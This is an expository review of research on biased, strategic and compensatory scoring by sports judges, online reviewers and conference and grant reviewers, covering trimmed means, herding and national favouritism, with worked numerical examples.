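The vote-trading result depends on comparing the same skater under different panels, which can mislead because her skating may have changed too. As a skater improves, her results can earn her federation the right to send a judge to major championships, and the federation has more reason to send one where it has a choice. She then scores higher with a compatriot on the panel because she is skating better, so δ is positive even if nobody has traded votes.

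Liu and Shen therefore added measures of quality, such as the skater's earlier placings at world championships and the choreographer of the programme, and the premium from the other judges became much weaker. They avoid calling this premium vote trading, since judges might be generous to a colleague's skaters out of courtesy. Differences in skater quality also complicate Zitzewitz's finding about judges at other events, because a federation with improving skaters may have more judges everywhere.

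At some competitions, almost every skater has a compatriot on the panel. If the other judges treat some skaters differently from others, the regression can then give some of those cases negative weight, so they are subtracted from the average instead of added. Liu and Shen found that this problem nearly disappears when they use only competitions with randomly drawn panels.

The evidence that judges act strategically is stronger where it rests on comparisons within a performance. In some competitions, a random draw sets the skating order, and judges favour compatriots less the later those compatriots skate. The effects of shared taste or familiarity wouldn't depend on the draw, so they can explain no more than the bias toward the last starter. At least a fifth of the average bias must therefore have some other cause.

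Judges also marked down their compatriots' close rivals. In the second half of a competition, they scored a rival about 0.26% lower if she skated soon after their compatriot, but only while the compatriot was still in contention. This is strategic but not compensatory, because nothing suggests that the judges were reacting to anyone else's scores.

Liu and Shen also found that between 2018/19 and 2021/22, judges favoured their compatriots more when more of those athletes' close rivals also had a compatriot on the panel. The increase was larger when the rivals' judges had a reputation for bias, which Liu and Shen estimated from marks in the two preceding seasons. This resembles the counter-exaggeration that Rausser and colleagues predict for committees, where each member exaggerates more because she expects the others to exaggerate. A judge might do this to keep the ranking fair or to help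 her own side win.

### Does compensation hold up in ski jumping?

Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2022), in *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, used the scores from every World Cup, World Championship and Olympic competition between 2010/11 and 2016/17. They confirmed that ski jumping judges favour compatriots, and that judges from more corrupt countries do so more. But they found no significant difference in the scores of jumpers with a compatriot on the panel.

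Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations* covers this same study, so its 77,000 evaluations are not separate evidence, but it adds some detail. The exact count is 76,775 scores from 203 competitions, or about 15,000 jumps at five scores each. Among the twelve countries with the most data, judges from all but Norway and Finland favoured their compatriots. Russian judges did so most, by 0.22 points, compared with a typical spread of 0.3 among judges of the same jump.

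Going by these figures, compensation would be hard to detect. If the other four judges fully offset the Russian judges under a plain mean, the gap of 0.22 would consist of a favour of 0.176 and a deduction of 0.044 from each of the others. Since judges score style in half points, each would be taking half a point off about one jump in eleven. For most countries the deduction would be even smaller, and it would have to be distinguished from ordinary variation in how well people jump. A result that isn't statistically significant could therefore mean that judges don't compensate, or that they compensate too little to detect.

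Bouwens, Hofmann and Lechner found that judges favoured jumpers who had a compatriot on the panel, which is the opposite of compensation. According to LMU, Hofmann's university in Munich, the data cover 126 competitions over five years, including some held without spectators during the pandemic. Braeunig notes that the effect was significant only in competitions without spectators. The three studies of ski jumping have therefore found a deduction, no clear difference and a bonus for such jumpers.

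Part of this may be because judges' habits changed over time, as Zitzewitz's data are roughly a decade older than those of Krumer and colleagues. But national bias doesn't seem to have declined significantly, so judges would still have had a reason to correct for it. The mix of countries could also matter, since Zitzewitz found larger deductions against judges from the most biased countries.

Krumer and colleagues report that the effect of a compatriot on the panel becomes much less significant once they control for home advantage. If host countries more often have a judge on the panel and jumpers score better at home, leaving out home advantage would make a compatriot judge look helpful. That could produce a bonus like the one Bouwens and colleagues found. Neither home advantage nor a tendency for improving athletes to have more compatriots on their panels would produce a deduction, so these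 objections weaken Zitzewitz's result for ski jumping less than his result for figure skating. His ski jumping estimate could still be due to chance or to the negative weights that Liu and Shen describe, and the larger sample from the 2010s did not reproduce it.

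## Freestyle skiing before and after extreme scores were dropped

Freeski halfpipe lets researchers compare how the same judges behave under a plain mean and when extreme scores are dropped, because the International Ski Federation (FIS) changed the sport's aggregation rule in the 2018/19 season. Ski jumping and figure skating records don't allow this comparison, since both sports discard extreme scores. Before the change, a halfpipe run's score was the mean of five judges' scores. Since then, panels have usually had six judges, and the score is the mean of the four left after the highest and lowest are dropped. In their 2026 study of trimming, Krumer and colleagues tested whether judges favoured their compatriots less under the new rule. The average favour fell by about two thirds, but the estimate is so imprecise that chance could explain the fall.

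### The rule change

In freeski halfpipe, skiers perform tricks on their way down a long, high-walled channel of snow. Each judge gives the whole run a single score from 0 to 100. According to FIS's *Snowboard & Freeski Park & Pipe Judges Handbook* (2023), judges consider a run's execution, difficulty, height, variety and novelty, and may use personal taste to separate two similar runs. No formula links these criteria to the score, so a judge could easily raise a favoured skier's score a little.

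Under FIS's *The International Freestyle Skiing Competition Rules (ICR)* (2018), all scores from a five-judge panel are averaged, while the highest and lowest scores from a six-judge panel are dropped. Trimming was therefore introduced along with an extra judge, and any study of the change has to separate their effects.

Halfpipe skiing may have switched to trimming to match snowboard halfpipe, which had always used it. FIS's *Key decisions of the Snowboard, Freestyle, and Freeski Committee* (2018) describes a continuing effort to align the two sports' rules. That reason for the switch would help the study, because if FIS had instead introduced trimming in response to a few unusually biased seasons, favouritism would probably have fallen afterwards under any rule.

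Krumer and colleagues collected 29,383 scores of 5,305 runs from World Cups, World Championships and Winter Olympics between 2012/13 and 2023/24. In about half of the runs (1,289 before the change and 1,361 after it), one of the judges came from the skier's country.

As in the studies of other sports, the regression compares a judge from the skier's own country with the other judges on the same run and adjusts for each judge's general leniency, in this case separately for each season. It estimates how far judges scored skiers from their own country above the rest of the panel when all scores were averaged, and how much that gap changed once extreme scores were dropped.

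### Smaller favours and fewer top scores

A simple measure of favouritism is how often judges give a compatriot the panel's highest score. On a panel of five, an unbiased judge would do so 20% of the time. Under the plain mean, judges did so in 28.1% of men's runs and 27.9% of women's, about 40% more often than unbiased judges would. Under trimming, panels had six judges, so the unbiased share was 16.7%. Judges then gave compatriots the top score in 19.4% of men's runs and 21.2% of women's, so the excess fell to 16% for men and 27% for women. The women's figure was still significantly above the unbiased share.

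These counts make no allowance for leniency. The regression does, and its estimates also fell. The table gives the average favour in points.

| | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 0.365 | 0.125 | −0.240 (0.168) |
| Men's finals | 0.635 | 0.105 | −0.530 (0.220) |
| Men's qualifications | 0.214 | 0.136 | −0.078 (0.178) |
| Women's finals | 0.477 | 0.468 | −0.009 (0.495) |
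| Women's qualifications | 0.387 | −0.016 | −0.403 (0.247) |

Even before the change, the favours were small. The typical spread among judges' scores for the same run was about 2.2 points. Because five judges' scores were averaged, a favour of 0.365 points from one judge raised the skier's score by 0.07. Favours were largest in men's finals, at 29% of the typical spread.

### How firm is the fall?

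Krumer and colleagues emphasise that favouritism was significant before the change and mostly insignificant after it, but that doesn't establish that favouritism itself changed. The estimated overall fall of 0.240 is only 1.4 times its standard error, and an estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. Plausible values run from a fall of 0.57 to a rise of 0.09. A calculation from the reported significance test puts the plausible upper limit for the remaining favouritism at 0.37, which would be no improvement.

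Men's finals are the only one of ten subgroups in which the drop is significant at the 5% level. This fits the idea that judges were responding to the rule, since one might then expect the biggest drop where the stakes are highest. But women's finals show almost no change, and with ten overlapping subgroups, one significant result could easily be luck. Krumer and colleagues suggest that scores for women's runs may depend more on judges' taste, though they could not test this.

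Many of the judges also changed. Of the 55 judges in the data, 29 judged before the scoring change and 38 after it, so only 12 judged in both periods. The regression doesn't compare the same judges' favouritism before and after the change, so part of the fall could come from new judges who were already less biased.

The extra judge is easier to deal with. Suppose the compatriot judge gives 90 and her four colleagues average 85, a gap of 5. If a sixth judge also gives 90, the colleagues' average rises to 86 and the gap shrinks to 4, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Krumer and colleagues treat this as the most extreme case in which the compatriot judge's score is still the highest. By their calculation, the larger panel can explain at most a 20% reduction in the measured favour, compared with the 66% they found. It probably explains less, because a new judge with no ties to the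 skier will tend to agree with the other colleagues. (The calculation leaves out any effect on behaviour. One score in six moves a mean less than one in five, so judges also had slightly less to gain from a favour.)

Even so, subtracting the full 20% leaves a fall of about 0.17 points. This is roughly one standard error, so the fall could be due to chance even if panel size is not the main explanation.

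FIS made another change soon afterwards. Head judges had always watched for extreme disagreement on the panel, and since about the 2019/20 season an automatic alert has flagged large gaps between scores for them. Krumer and colleagues note that the spread of scores did not narrow after the alert was introduced. The alert could still have discouraged favouritism, because removing a favour of a third of a point would hardly change a spread of two points. The two changes came only a season or so apart, so their effects are hard to separate.

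It would help to compare halfpipe with a sport whose rule stayed the same. Liu and Shen found that favouritism among figure skating judges also dropped in 2018/19, although figure skating had trimmed scores throughout. If international judges were generally becoming more careful in those years, halfpipe judges might have improved without trimming. Snowboard halfpipe would be a closer comparison, but Krumer and colleagues did not include it.

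### How a deleted score can raise the result

Suppose a judge thinks a compatriot's run is worth 86, and the other five judges give it 84, 85, 86, 87 and 88. The table shows how the score she gives would change the result.

| Her report | Trimmed mean | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | 86 | 86 |
| 87 | 86.25 | 86.17 |
| 88 | 86.5 | 86.33 |
| 95 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| 100 | 86.5 | 88.33 |

If she reports 95 instead of an honest 86, the panel drops her score, but the result still rises by half a point. The 88, which the panel would otherwise have dropped, now counts in place of her 86.

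Dropping the highest and lowest scores limits how much a judge can gain by inflating her score. Once she matches the highest of the other scores, raising hers further has no effect on the result. Under a plain mean of six scores, every extra point adds a sixth of a point.

Trimming does not reduce the effect of small favours on average. In the example, raising the judge's score from 86 to 87 adds more to the trimmed mean than to the plain mean, because only four scores count. At other times her score will be dropped and a small favour will have no effect. An honest judge's score counts about two thirds of the time, with a weight of one quarter, so its average weight is about one sixth, the same as in a plain mean of six scores.

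Trimming therefore removes little of a typical judge's favouritism. Liu and Shen calculate that on a nine-judge figure skating panel, such a judge's favouritism moves a trimmed mean about 97% as much as it moves a plain mean. Even for a judge more biased than 95% of the others, the figure is 87.5%.

Trimming also offers little protection against two judges who work together. If the other judge who gave 86 joins in and both report 95, the panel drops only one of the 95s and the result rises to 88.75, close to the 89 that a plain mean would give. FIS requires every judge on a panel to come from a different country, so two judges from the same country can't do this, but judges who trade favours could.

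### Reputation

A judge who adds a third of a point to her compatriots' scores therefore raises their final scores about as much under a trimmed mean as under a plain mean with the same number of judges. If trimming did make halfpipe judges fairer, they were more likely protecting their reputations than responding to a change in how much their bias could affect the result.

Judges' scores were public before 2018/19 too, but the official results now mark the deleted ones. Krumer and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off. A judge who only wants her compatriot to win should give the highest score, even though it will be deleted, while one who wants to look impartial should try to keep her score among those that count. One deleted score is weak evidence of bias, since two of a six-judge panel's scores are deleted on every run, but it is harder to excuse a judge whose scores for compatriots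 are repeatedly deleted for being the highest.

FIS can downgrade, suspend or withdraw the licence of a judge who favours skiers because of their nationality, and a head judge may replace any judge who ignores the judging criteria. Krumer and colleagues know of no direct penalty for extreme scores, but they think that giving them often could harm a judge's career.

Figure skating gives some support to this explanation, since favouritism there fell as reviews of judges' marks became stricter, while the rule for dropping extreme scores stayed the same. Reviewers now compare the total a judge gives a skater with the totals for the two skaters placed just above and the two just below.

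Reputation might also explain why mild trimming had so little effect in the Cyprus laboratory experiment, since those students had assigned targets and no standing as impartial experts to protect.

### Favours and corrections

The halfpipe study can't show whether judges compensate for favouritism, because its measure of favouritism also rises when a compatriot judge's colleagues mark the skier down. Part of the fall in this measure in halfpipe could have come from the colleagues, if they used to mark favoured skiers down and stopped because they relied on trimming to deal with biased scores.

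Trimming doesn't prevent such corrections. In the example, the compatriot judge's 95 raised the result to 86.5. If the other judge who gave 86 reports 80 instead, trimming removes both the 95 and the 80, and the result is 86 again. The official results would then show two deleted outliers, one a favour and the other an attempt to cancel it.

Judges would find it hard to compensate precisely for a colleague's favouritism. FIS requires them to score independently and forbids them to discuss a skier's score unless the head judge starts the discussion, so they would have to guess the size of the favouritism from the colleague's nationality and past scores.

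Detecting compensation would require the kind of comparison Zitzewitz made in ski jumping, because simple averages can mislead. Under the plain mean, foreign judges gave an average of 56.5 points to men with a compatriot on the panel and 49.0 to men without one. This gap, which looks like the opposite of compensation, probably arose because countries with strong skiers also supply many of the judges.

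## Online reviews and comment votes

People who review books online or vote on comments can usually see the score so far, whereas halfpipe judges have to guess what their colleagues will give. Seeing the score makes it easier both to compensate for it and to follow it. In experiments that randomly changed the scores people saw, they mostly followed high scores, but their reactions to low scores varied. Reviews on shopping sites tend to go against the existing average, but this can happen even if every reviewer is honest.

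### A random first vote

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on a news site whose users vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, it lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. The researchers gave some new comments a random up-vote, others a random down-vote, and left the rest alone. Observatório da Imprensa reports 4,049 up-votes and 1,942 down-votes, so about 94% of the comments were the comparison group. Because the votes were random, later differences between the groups must have come from the votes, not from the comments' quality.

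The first person to see a comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it if it had already been given an up-vote than if it had been left untouched. Comments given this up-vote ended with scores 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach at least 10, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings* (2014). Readers didn't down-vote these comments more often than usual, so they showed no sign of correcting the undeserved vote.

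Down-votes attracted more down-votes, but even more up-votes. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers followed the negative vote and others corrected it, and that the two reactions cancelled out in the final scores.

The corrections resemble compensatory rating, since readers responded to someone else's vote by voting the other way. But a compensating reader should also want to cancel an undeserved up-vote, and readers didn't do that. The extra up-votes could also have come from extra attention, because both kinds of random vote made people more likely to vote, and users of this site tended to vote up. Suppose four readers would normally vote on a comment, three up and one down, for a score of 2. If a random down-vote draws attention to the comment, eight readers might vote honestly in the same proportions and add 4 points. After subtracting the random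 vote, the score is 3, which is higher than it would have been without the down-vote.

Taylor reports that the random votes also changed the proportion of up-votes that users gave, so attention was not the whole explanation. The sociologist Duncan Watts, commenting on the study for MIT News, described the corrections as friends stepping in. If he is right, some of the corrections were favouritism rather than compensation.

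In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) gave random votes to about two thirds of a sample of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments on Reddit. Four days later, not counting these votes, up-voted posts had scores 11% higher on average than posts they had not voted on, and down-voted posts had scores 5% lower. A down-vote lowered comments' final scores by 37%, but an up-vote made no clear difference to them.

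Reddit uses votes to decide what people see, so this result may not reflect herding on negative votes. By default the site shows only the top 200 comments on a post, so in a long thread a single down-vote can push a comment out of sight. Fewer people then vote on it, whatever they would have thought of it. The earlier experiment is a better test of how readers react to a score, because its site sorted comments by how recent they were.

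Herding may also be weaker when people know what they are rating. *Culling the Herd* describes an experiment that moved films up or down in lists of customers' ratings on a video-on-demand service. The lists influenced customers, but there was little evidence of lasting bias. Customers had to pay for these films and already knew a good deal about them.

### Posting only when it makes a difference

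On Amazon, later reviewers tend to disagree with earlier ones. Wu and Huberman (2008), in *Public Discourse in the Web Does Not Exhibit Group Polarization*, studied 16,454 bestselling books with at least 20 ratings each. The average twentieth rating was about 0.4 stars lower than the average first rating. The typical gap between a new rating and the average its author could see also grew as ratings accumulated. If reviewers had all come from the same pool and ignored one another, that gap would have shrunk slightly, because an average becomes steadier as ratings are added.

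Amazon required a written review with each rating, and these reviews averaged about 180 words. It is puzzling that anyone would go to that trouble for a book that already had plenty of reviews. Wu and Huberman suggest that people are more likely to post when they can move the result. If n people have given an average of m, a new rating of x moves the average by

|x − m| / (n + 1)

Suppose a reader will write a review only if it moves the average by at least 0.1 stars. Her rating must differ from the average by at least one star after nine ratings, and by at least three stars after 29. Readers who agree with the average drop out first, so later reviews increasingly come from people who disagree.

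These reviewers may all be giving honest scores. They are strategic about whether to post, not about what score to give, so this is not strategic rating as defined here. The average still moves back toward the middle, much as it would if reviewers were compensating.

Wu and Huberman looked for the effect of effort on ratings at the film site IMDb, where users can just click on a star rating or also write a comment. People who wrote comments gave lower ratings than users as a whole to 50 of the highest-rated films released after 2000, and higher ratings to 50 of the lowest-rated films. This fits the explanation, though people who write comments may also have different tastes from people who only click. Wu and Huberman saw strong polarisation instead on a site where users could agree or disagree with a claim with one click.

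They also warn that a book's later reviewers may be a different kind of people from the earlier ones. Amazon's readers generally marked high ratings as more helpful than low ones, which suggests that the critical later reviews did not represent most readers' views.

### Honest ratings that look like corrections

Regression to the mean can produce the same pattern by chance. Suppose a kettle's buyers would give it 4 stars on average, but the first five happen to average 4.6. The next few buyers will probably average about 4, even if none of them has seen the 4.6. *Are Minority Opinions Shared Less?* followed 76 products on a shopping site for up to six weeks. New ratings tended to be lower than a product's average if that average was above 3, and higher if it was below 3. Either regression to the mean or a tendency for people with minority opinions to speak up could explain these results.

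Chance affects an average less as ratings accumulate. The products in that study began with anywhere from 2 to 5,173 ratings, so regression to the mean should have been strong for products with only a few ratings and almost absent for those with thousands. If new ratings still pulled against an average based on thousands, something else would have to be the cause. For the Amazon books, regression could explain the fall in ratings if lucky early reviews helped some books become bestsellers, but it would not explain why new ratings moved further and further from the average.

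A product's customers can also change. An author's fans buy a new book first, and its high rating then attracts people who like such books less. They give it lower ratings because they enjoyed it less, not because they want to bring the average down. Besbes and Scarsini (2018) model a market where people buy and review a product only if they expect to like it. In this market, customers who don't account for who writes the reviews overestimate the product's quality.

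Finally, the existing ratings can affect who posts. *To post or not to post* (Möller-Herm, Gottschalk and Mafael, 2025) reports seven experiments in which frequent reviewers preferred to post when their opinion was in the minority, which they saw as a chance to express their identity as reviewers. Infrequent reviewers were reluctant to post in the same situation because they saw a social risk. A small group of frequent reviewers could therefore move an average toward their opinion while most of the people who agree with them stay silent.

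To tell these explanations apart, a site could randomly show some customers a higher average rating than others after they had used the product. The table shows how the ratings of customers who saw the higher average should differ from those of the other customers under each explanation.

| Explanation | Effect of showing a higher average |
|---|---|
| Compensation | Lower ratings |
| Herding | Higher ratings |
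| Regression to the mean | None |
| Changing customers | None |
| Choice of who posts | Lower or higher posted ratings, but none if everyone has to rate |

The timing matters because raising the average before people bought the product would attract less suitable customers, whose honest low ratings would look like compensation.

Even with the right timing, some people may just enjoy contradicting the crowd. To separate them from compensating reviewers, the site could publish the median score for some products and tell reviewers it is doing so. This would remove the reason to exaggerate for reviewers who only want to move the result, but not for those who like to disagree.

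### Telling hotel guests about earlier ratings

Cicognani, Figini and Magnani (2022), in *Social Influence Bias in Ratings*, used a similar design at a seaside hotel in Rimini, Italy. Guests checking out received a flyer with a link to a questionnaire. Some questionnaires, chosen at random, included a statement that at least 17 earlier guests had rated the hotel 5 out of 5, others included a statement that at least 17 had rated it 3, and the rest gave no information. Both statements were true. The guests had already stayed at the hotel, so the information couldn't affect who became a customer.

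Guests who read about other guests' ratings of 5 rated the hotel higher than those who read nothing, and were about 32% more likely to give a 5 themselves. Guests who read about ratings of 3 rated the hotel about the same as those who read nothing, so they neither followed the low ratings nor rated higher to offset them.

This is better evidence for herding than against compensation. The average rating in the experiment was 4.6, so a guest who wanted to offset the 3s had little room to rate higher. The guests were also filling in a questionnaire, not posting a public review, and may not have thought their ratings would affect an average. The groups were also small, with 21 to 24 guests in each, because only 67 of the 400 flyers led to a usable response.

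Guests were more easily influenced if they were staying for the first time or had never posted an online review. This suggests that people herd less when they have more experience to rely on, as the video-on-demand customers may have done. Cicognani and colleagues also found that people who usually post reviews gave the hotel almost the same average rating as those who don't (4.63 and 4.59), so who posts would have made little difference to this hotel's score.

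### A restaurant's reviews over time

Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, looked for reactions to earlier ratings in 134,730 Yelp reviews of restaurants in Seattle. They describe a diner who expects a 4-star meal from the reviews, has a 3-star meal and gives 2 stars. She is disappointed, but she also wants to pull the average closer to her own experience. Leaving aside how lenient each reviewer is, their model is

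rating = (1 − ρ) × own impression + ρ × estimated quality

The estimated quality is what a careful reader would infer from the earlier ratings and her own visit. The weight ρ (rho) is positive if reviewers herd and negative if they exaggerate their disagreement. If the diner's estimate is still about 4 after her meal, a ρ of −1 produces her rating of 2, because 2 × 3 − 4 = 2.

Restaurants also change, and this can look like herding. If a new chef improves the food, several reviewers in a row will give high ratings without having influenced one another. Dai and colleagues separate herding from changes in quality by using the irregular timing of reviews, since a restaurant is more likely to have changed between consecutive reviews a year apart than between reviews a day apart. They also use the spread of the ratings. If quality stays the same, ratings move closer together over time when reviewers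 herd and further apart when they exaggerate their differences.

When quality is held constant in the model, reviewers appear to herd. When quality can change every quarter, ρ is about 0.01 for "elite" reviewers, who have a Yelp badge for writing many good reviews, and −0.12 for everyone else. An ordinary reviewer in the diner's position would therefore lean toward 2.88 instead of 3. Full compensation would require a far larger shift. If 32 earlier reviewers had given the restaurant an average of 4, a diner who wanted the average to be 3 would need to report −29, so she would get closest by giving 1 star.

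Even this small effect depends on the assumption about how reviewers interpret earlier ratings. Dai and colleagues also tried a version in which reviewers look only at the simple average, and ρ for ordinary reviewers shrank to −0.007. This weakens the case for compensation, because Yelp displays the simple average and a compensating diner would want to move it. However, this version fits the data less well.

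The model also can't rule out selection, because the data include only people who posted. Ordinary diners may be more likely to write a review when a meal differs from what they expected. They would then seem to be exaggerating even if they all gave honest scores. The Yelp result is also hard to reconcile with the experiments by Möller-Herm and colleagues, in which frequent reviewers were the ones who liked to disagree. Perhaps infrequent reviewers post a minority opinion only when they feel strongly.

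### What happens to the average

In a survey of the research, *Biases in online reputation systems*, Sterner (2026) explains why collecting more reviews doesn't correct for herding. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but when reviewers copy one another, each new review partly repeats the earlier ones, so a hundred reviews may contain no more information than a few dozen independent ones. When reviewers compensate instead, later reviewers offset the errors of earlier ones.

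Suppose a seller posts ten fake 5-star reviews of a product that every real customer thinks deserves 3. The table compares honest reviewers, who give it 3, with compensating reviewers, who give whatever score brings the average closest to 3, and herding reviewers, who give a score halfway between 3 and the current average.

| Real reviews after the ten fakes | Honest | Compensating | Herding |
|---|---|---|---|
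| 10 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 90 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The first ten compensating reviewers all give 1 star, which exactly cancels the fake reviews, and everyone after them can give an honest 3. With herding reviewers, the average is still well above 3 after 90 reviews. If they followed the current average completely, it would stay at 5.

This agrees with the 2013 working paper by Besbes and Scarsini, in which herding can distort the average much more than compensation does. According to Columbia Business School, the average settles in both cases, but it may settle above or below the average people would have produced without seeing one another's reviews. The researchers call this difference the bias gap. In their model, products usually keep their positions relative to competitors, so a shopper who compares two averages may still choose the better product even if both are wrong.

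Compensation can create a bias gap when customers disagree. Suppose half of them think a product deserves 5 stars and half think it deserves 4. Honest reviews would average 4.5. But while the average is above 4, customers who want it to be 4 will compensate by giving 1 star, and those who want it to be 5 can give no more than 5. The average falls to 4 and stays close to it. Customers who want a lower score have more influence because they can rate further below the average than the others can rate above it.

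### Hiding the average

A site can prevent both behaviours by hiding existing ratings until a reviewer has submitted their own. Reddit briefly hides the scores of new comments, and some shops email customers a link to a review page that shows no earlier ratings. Sterner considers this a better remedy for herding than encouraging more people to post, because it makes the reviews independent again.

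Hiding the average rating from customers while they write reviews doesn't work perfectly, because they may remember it from when they chose the product. This should matter less the longer they wait before writing. Shoppers still need to see the average, so a site can hide it only from people who are writing reviews.

Hiding ratings may also change who writes reviews. People who post mainly to correct a score lose that reason if they can't see it. But Möller-Herm and colleagues cite a study by Askalidis and colleagues in which email invitations that didn't show earlier ratings brought in a new group of reviewers. Sterner notes that these invited reviews were more positive on average than the others. He also cites research on Tripadvisor finding that asking hotel guests for reviews increased the total number but reduced the number written unprompted. Sites often combine invited and unprompted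 reviews, so a hotel's average can rise just because it sends more invitations.

Hiding the average also removes any protection that compensation gives against fake reviews. In the example with ten fakes, both the compensating and the herding reviewers would rate honestly if they couldn't see the average. After ten real reviews the average would be 4, which is worse than the 3 that compensating reviewers would produce but better than the 4.4 that herding reviewers would. The experiments found more herding than compensation when people saw high scores, so hiding the average would probably do more good than harm against fake praise. Its effect on fake criticism is harder to judge, because readers of the news site corrected undeserved down-votes when they could see them. A site could instead leave the average visible and charge for extreme ratings, as researchers have tried with crowd workers,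 but a reviewer who gives 1 star to cancel a fake 5 would also have to pay.

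## Conference reviewers who see each other's scores

Some conferences show reviewers each other's scores only after they have submitted their own. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, reviewers then see the other reviews and the authors' reply, and may change their scores. Most keep their first score, and the changes bring scores closer together on average. This looks like herding, but the authors' replies and requests from the chairs could also cause it. Some reviewers may also be compensating for others' scores, though the only reports of that come from grant panels.

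### How ICLR reaches a decision

In 2024 and 2025, three to five reviewers typically gave each paper submitted to ICLR a rating of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, according to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025). An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, then recommended whether to accept the paper. The chair sees the average rating but doesn't have to follow it. ICLR advises chairs to list the points reviewers raised and explain which ones deserved consideration.

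*Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (Arous, Kennard and colleagues, 2026) reports 2023 interviews with 27 people who had chaired for ICLR. Eighteen of them relied on long, detailed reviews that gave evidence, so a reviewer who gave an extreme score with little justification might not have much influence. But five worried about whether they should overrule reviewers at all.

In practice, acceptance decisions depend heavily on the average rating. Yang, Wei and Pei (2025), in *Paper Copilot*, grouped ICLR papers by average rating and measured how unpredictable the decisions were within each group. Decisions had generally become less predictable as submissions grew, but in 2025, with a record 11,672 submissions, they followed the average much more closely than that trend implied. A reviewer can gain more by shifting a score when decisions follow the average closely.

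The spread of the ratings may matter too. Among papers just above the borderline, chairs accepted more of those whose reviewers agreed. Just below it, they accepted more of those whose reviewers disagreed, perhaps because one enthusiastic reviewer can get a paper accepted. Yang and colleagues say this pattern needs more checking. If it holds up, an exaggerated score could sway a chair by changing the spread of the ratings as well as their average.

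### What happened to 74,000 reviews

The website that hosts ICLR's reviews shows only the final ratings. Kargaran and colleagues also saved the earlier ratings, for about 19,000 papers and over 74,000 reviews.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings unchanged | 81% | 75% |
| Ratings raised | 17% | 23% |
| Ratings lowered | 1% | 1% |
| Fall in disagreement | 10% | 9% |

Disagreement here means the average difference between two reviewers' scores for the same paper. If four reviewers give 5, 6, 6 and 8, the six pairs differ by an average of 1.5 points. Across all papers in 2025, disagreement fell from about 1.46 to 1.33.

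Kargaran and colleagues also found that the best predictor of a change was the reviewer's own first rating, since low ratings tended to go up and high ones tended to go down. The next best was the average of the other reviewers' ratings. The higher it was, the more likely a reviewer was to raise their own. Gao and colleagues (2019) had found much the same in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, a study of a 2018 computational linguistics conference, where the best predictor was the gap between a reviewer's score and the others' average.

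Herding is only one of several possible explanations for these results. Sixteen of the 27 chairs encouraged reviewers with strongly divergent views or weak arguments to read the other reviews. Gao and colleagues called the effect "peer pressure", but explained in a later correction that they meant an incentive to reach consensus, which chairs often explicitly encourage. An authors' reply can also clear up a misunderstanding that only the lowest scorer had. And a reviewer who rereads the paper and notices a strength she had missed will move toward colleagues who noticed it the first time, even if she ignores their scores.

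Authors' replies probably explain a good part of the change at ICLR, because reviewers there raised 13 to 17 ratings for every one they lowered. If reviewers had only been moving toward one another, the numbers of increases and decreases should have been closer, as they were at the 2018 conference, where reviewers raised 245 scores and lowered 248.

Disagreement between reviewers fell by 41% in 2024 and 48% in 2025 on papers that ICLR chose for talks, but by only 6% to 7% on rejected papers. Kargaran and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers of strong papers influence one another more. However, a paper rated 6, 8, 8 and 8 is more likely to get a talk if the 6 becomes an 8, so the papers chosen for talks are disproportionately those whose reviewers converged on a high rating.

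### Where compensation could hide

Suppose three reviewers give a paper 6, 6 and 8, and a fourth, whose honest score is 5, wants the average to be 5. The average is 6.25. A herding reviewer would raise the 5 to a 6, while a compensating reviewer would lower it to 1, bringing the average down to 5.25. At ICLR, compensation would look like a reviewer moving away from the others' scores after seeing them.

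Reviewers lowered only a little over 1% of ratings, so downward compensation of this kind must have been rare. But the fall in disagreement doesn't rule it out. In a hypothetical set of 100 papers, each starts with ratings of 5, 6, 6 and 8. The 5 becomes a 6 on 47 papers and a 1 on five. Average disagreement still falls by 9%, as it did in 2025, even though five of the 400 reviewers compensated as strongly as the scale allows.

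Upward compensation would be harder to spot because so many ratings rose. In 2025, the ratings that were raised went from an average of 4.64 to 6.34. On papers whose average rating rose, that average went from 5.21 to 5.97. Reviewers who raised a rating seem to have started below their colleagues and finished above them, and the pattern was the same in 2024. (The comparison is rough, since the two averages weight papers differently and the scale has no 4, 7 or 9.) A reviewer who only wanted to agree with colleagues would have no reason to go above their ratings. A reviewer might report an 8 because the authors convinced them that the paper deserves it, or because they think it deserves a 6 and want to offset a colleague's 3.

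A reviewer can also compensate by leaving her score unchanged. If the authors persuade her that her 3 should be a 5, she may keep the 3 because the other reviewers' ratings already seem too high. This probably explains few of the unchanged ratings, since in both years most of them came from reviewers who wrote nothing in the discussion.

Yang and colleagues found that agreement between reviewers dropped sharply when the discussion opened in 2025 and recovered later. Compensation could explain the drop, but so could a reply that convinced only some reviewers, so the timing doesn't establish compensation either. Kargaran and colleagues had no comparison group of reviewers who couldn't see the other scores, so they make no causal claims.

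### Grant reviewers who saw invented scores

An experiment can avoid this problem by choosing at random which scores reviewers see. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues did this in *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2021), using two real grant competitions run by a US medical school, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw a range of scores that the researchers had made up but attributed to other reviewers. Evaluators could then change their own score, and the proposals with the highest average scores won funding.

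When evaluators changed a score, they moved it toward the invented scores more than 99% of the time, and only two changes went the other way. Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own took off 0.73 points on average, and those who saw higher scores added 0.46, on scales that ran from 1 to 8 or 9. A small control group saw only their own scores again and changed none of them.

This is the best evidence that reviewers herd, and it suggests that compensation is not a common reaction. It is an imperfect test of compensation, because the evaluators had a reason to offset the other scores only if they knew or assumed that the average would decide the outcome. They also didn't know how many other reviewers there were, so they couldn't have worked out how far to shift their own scores.

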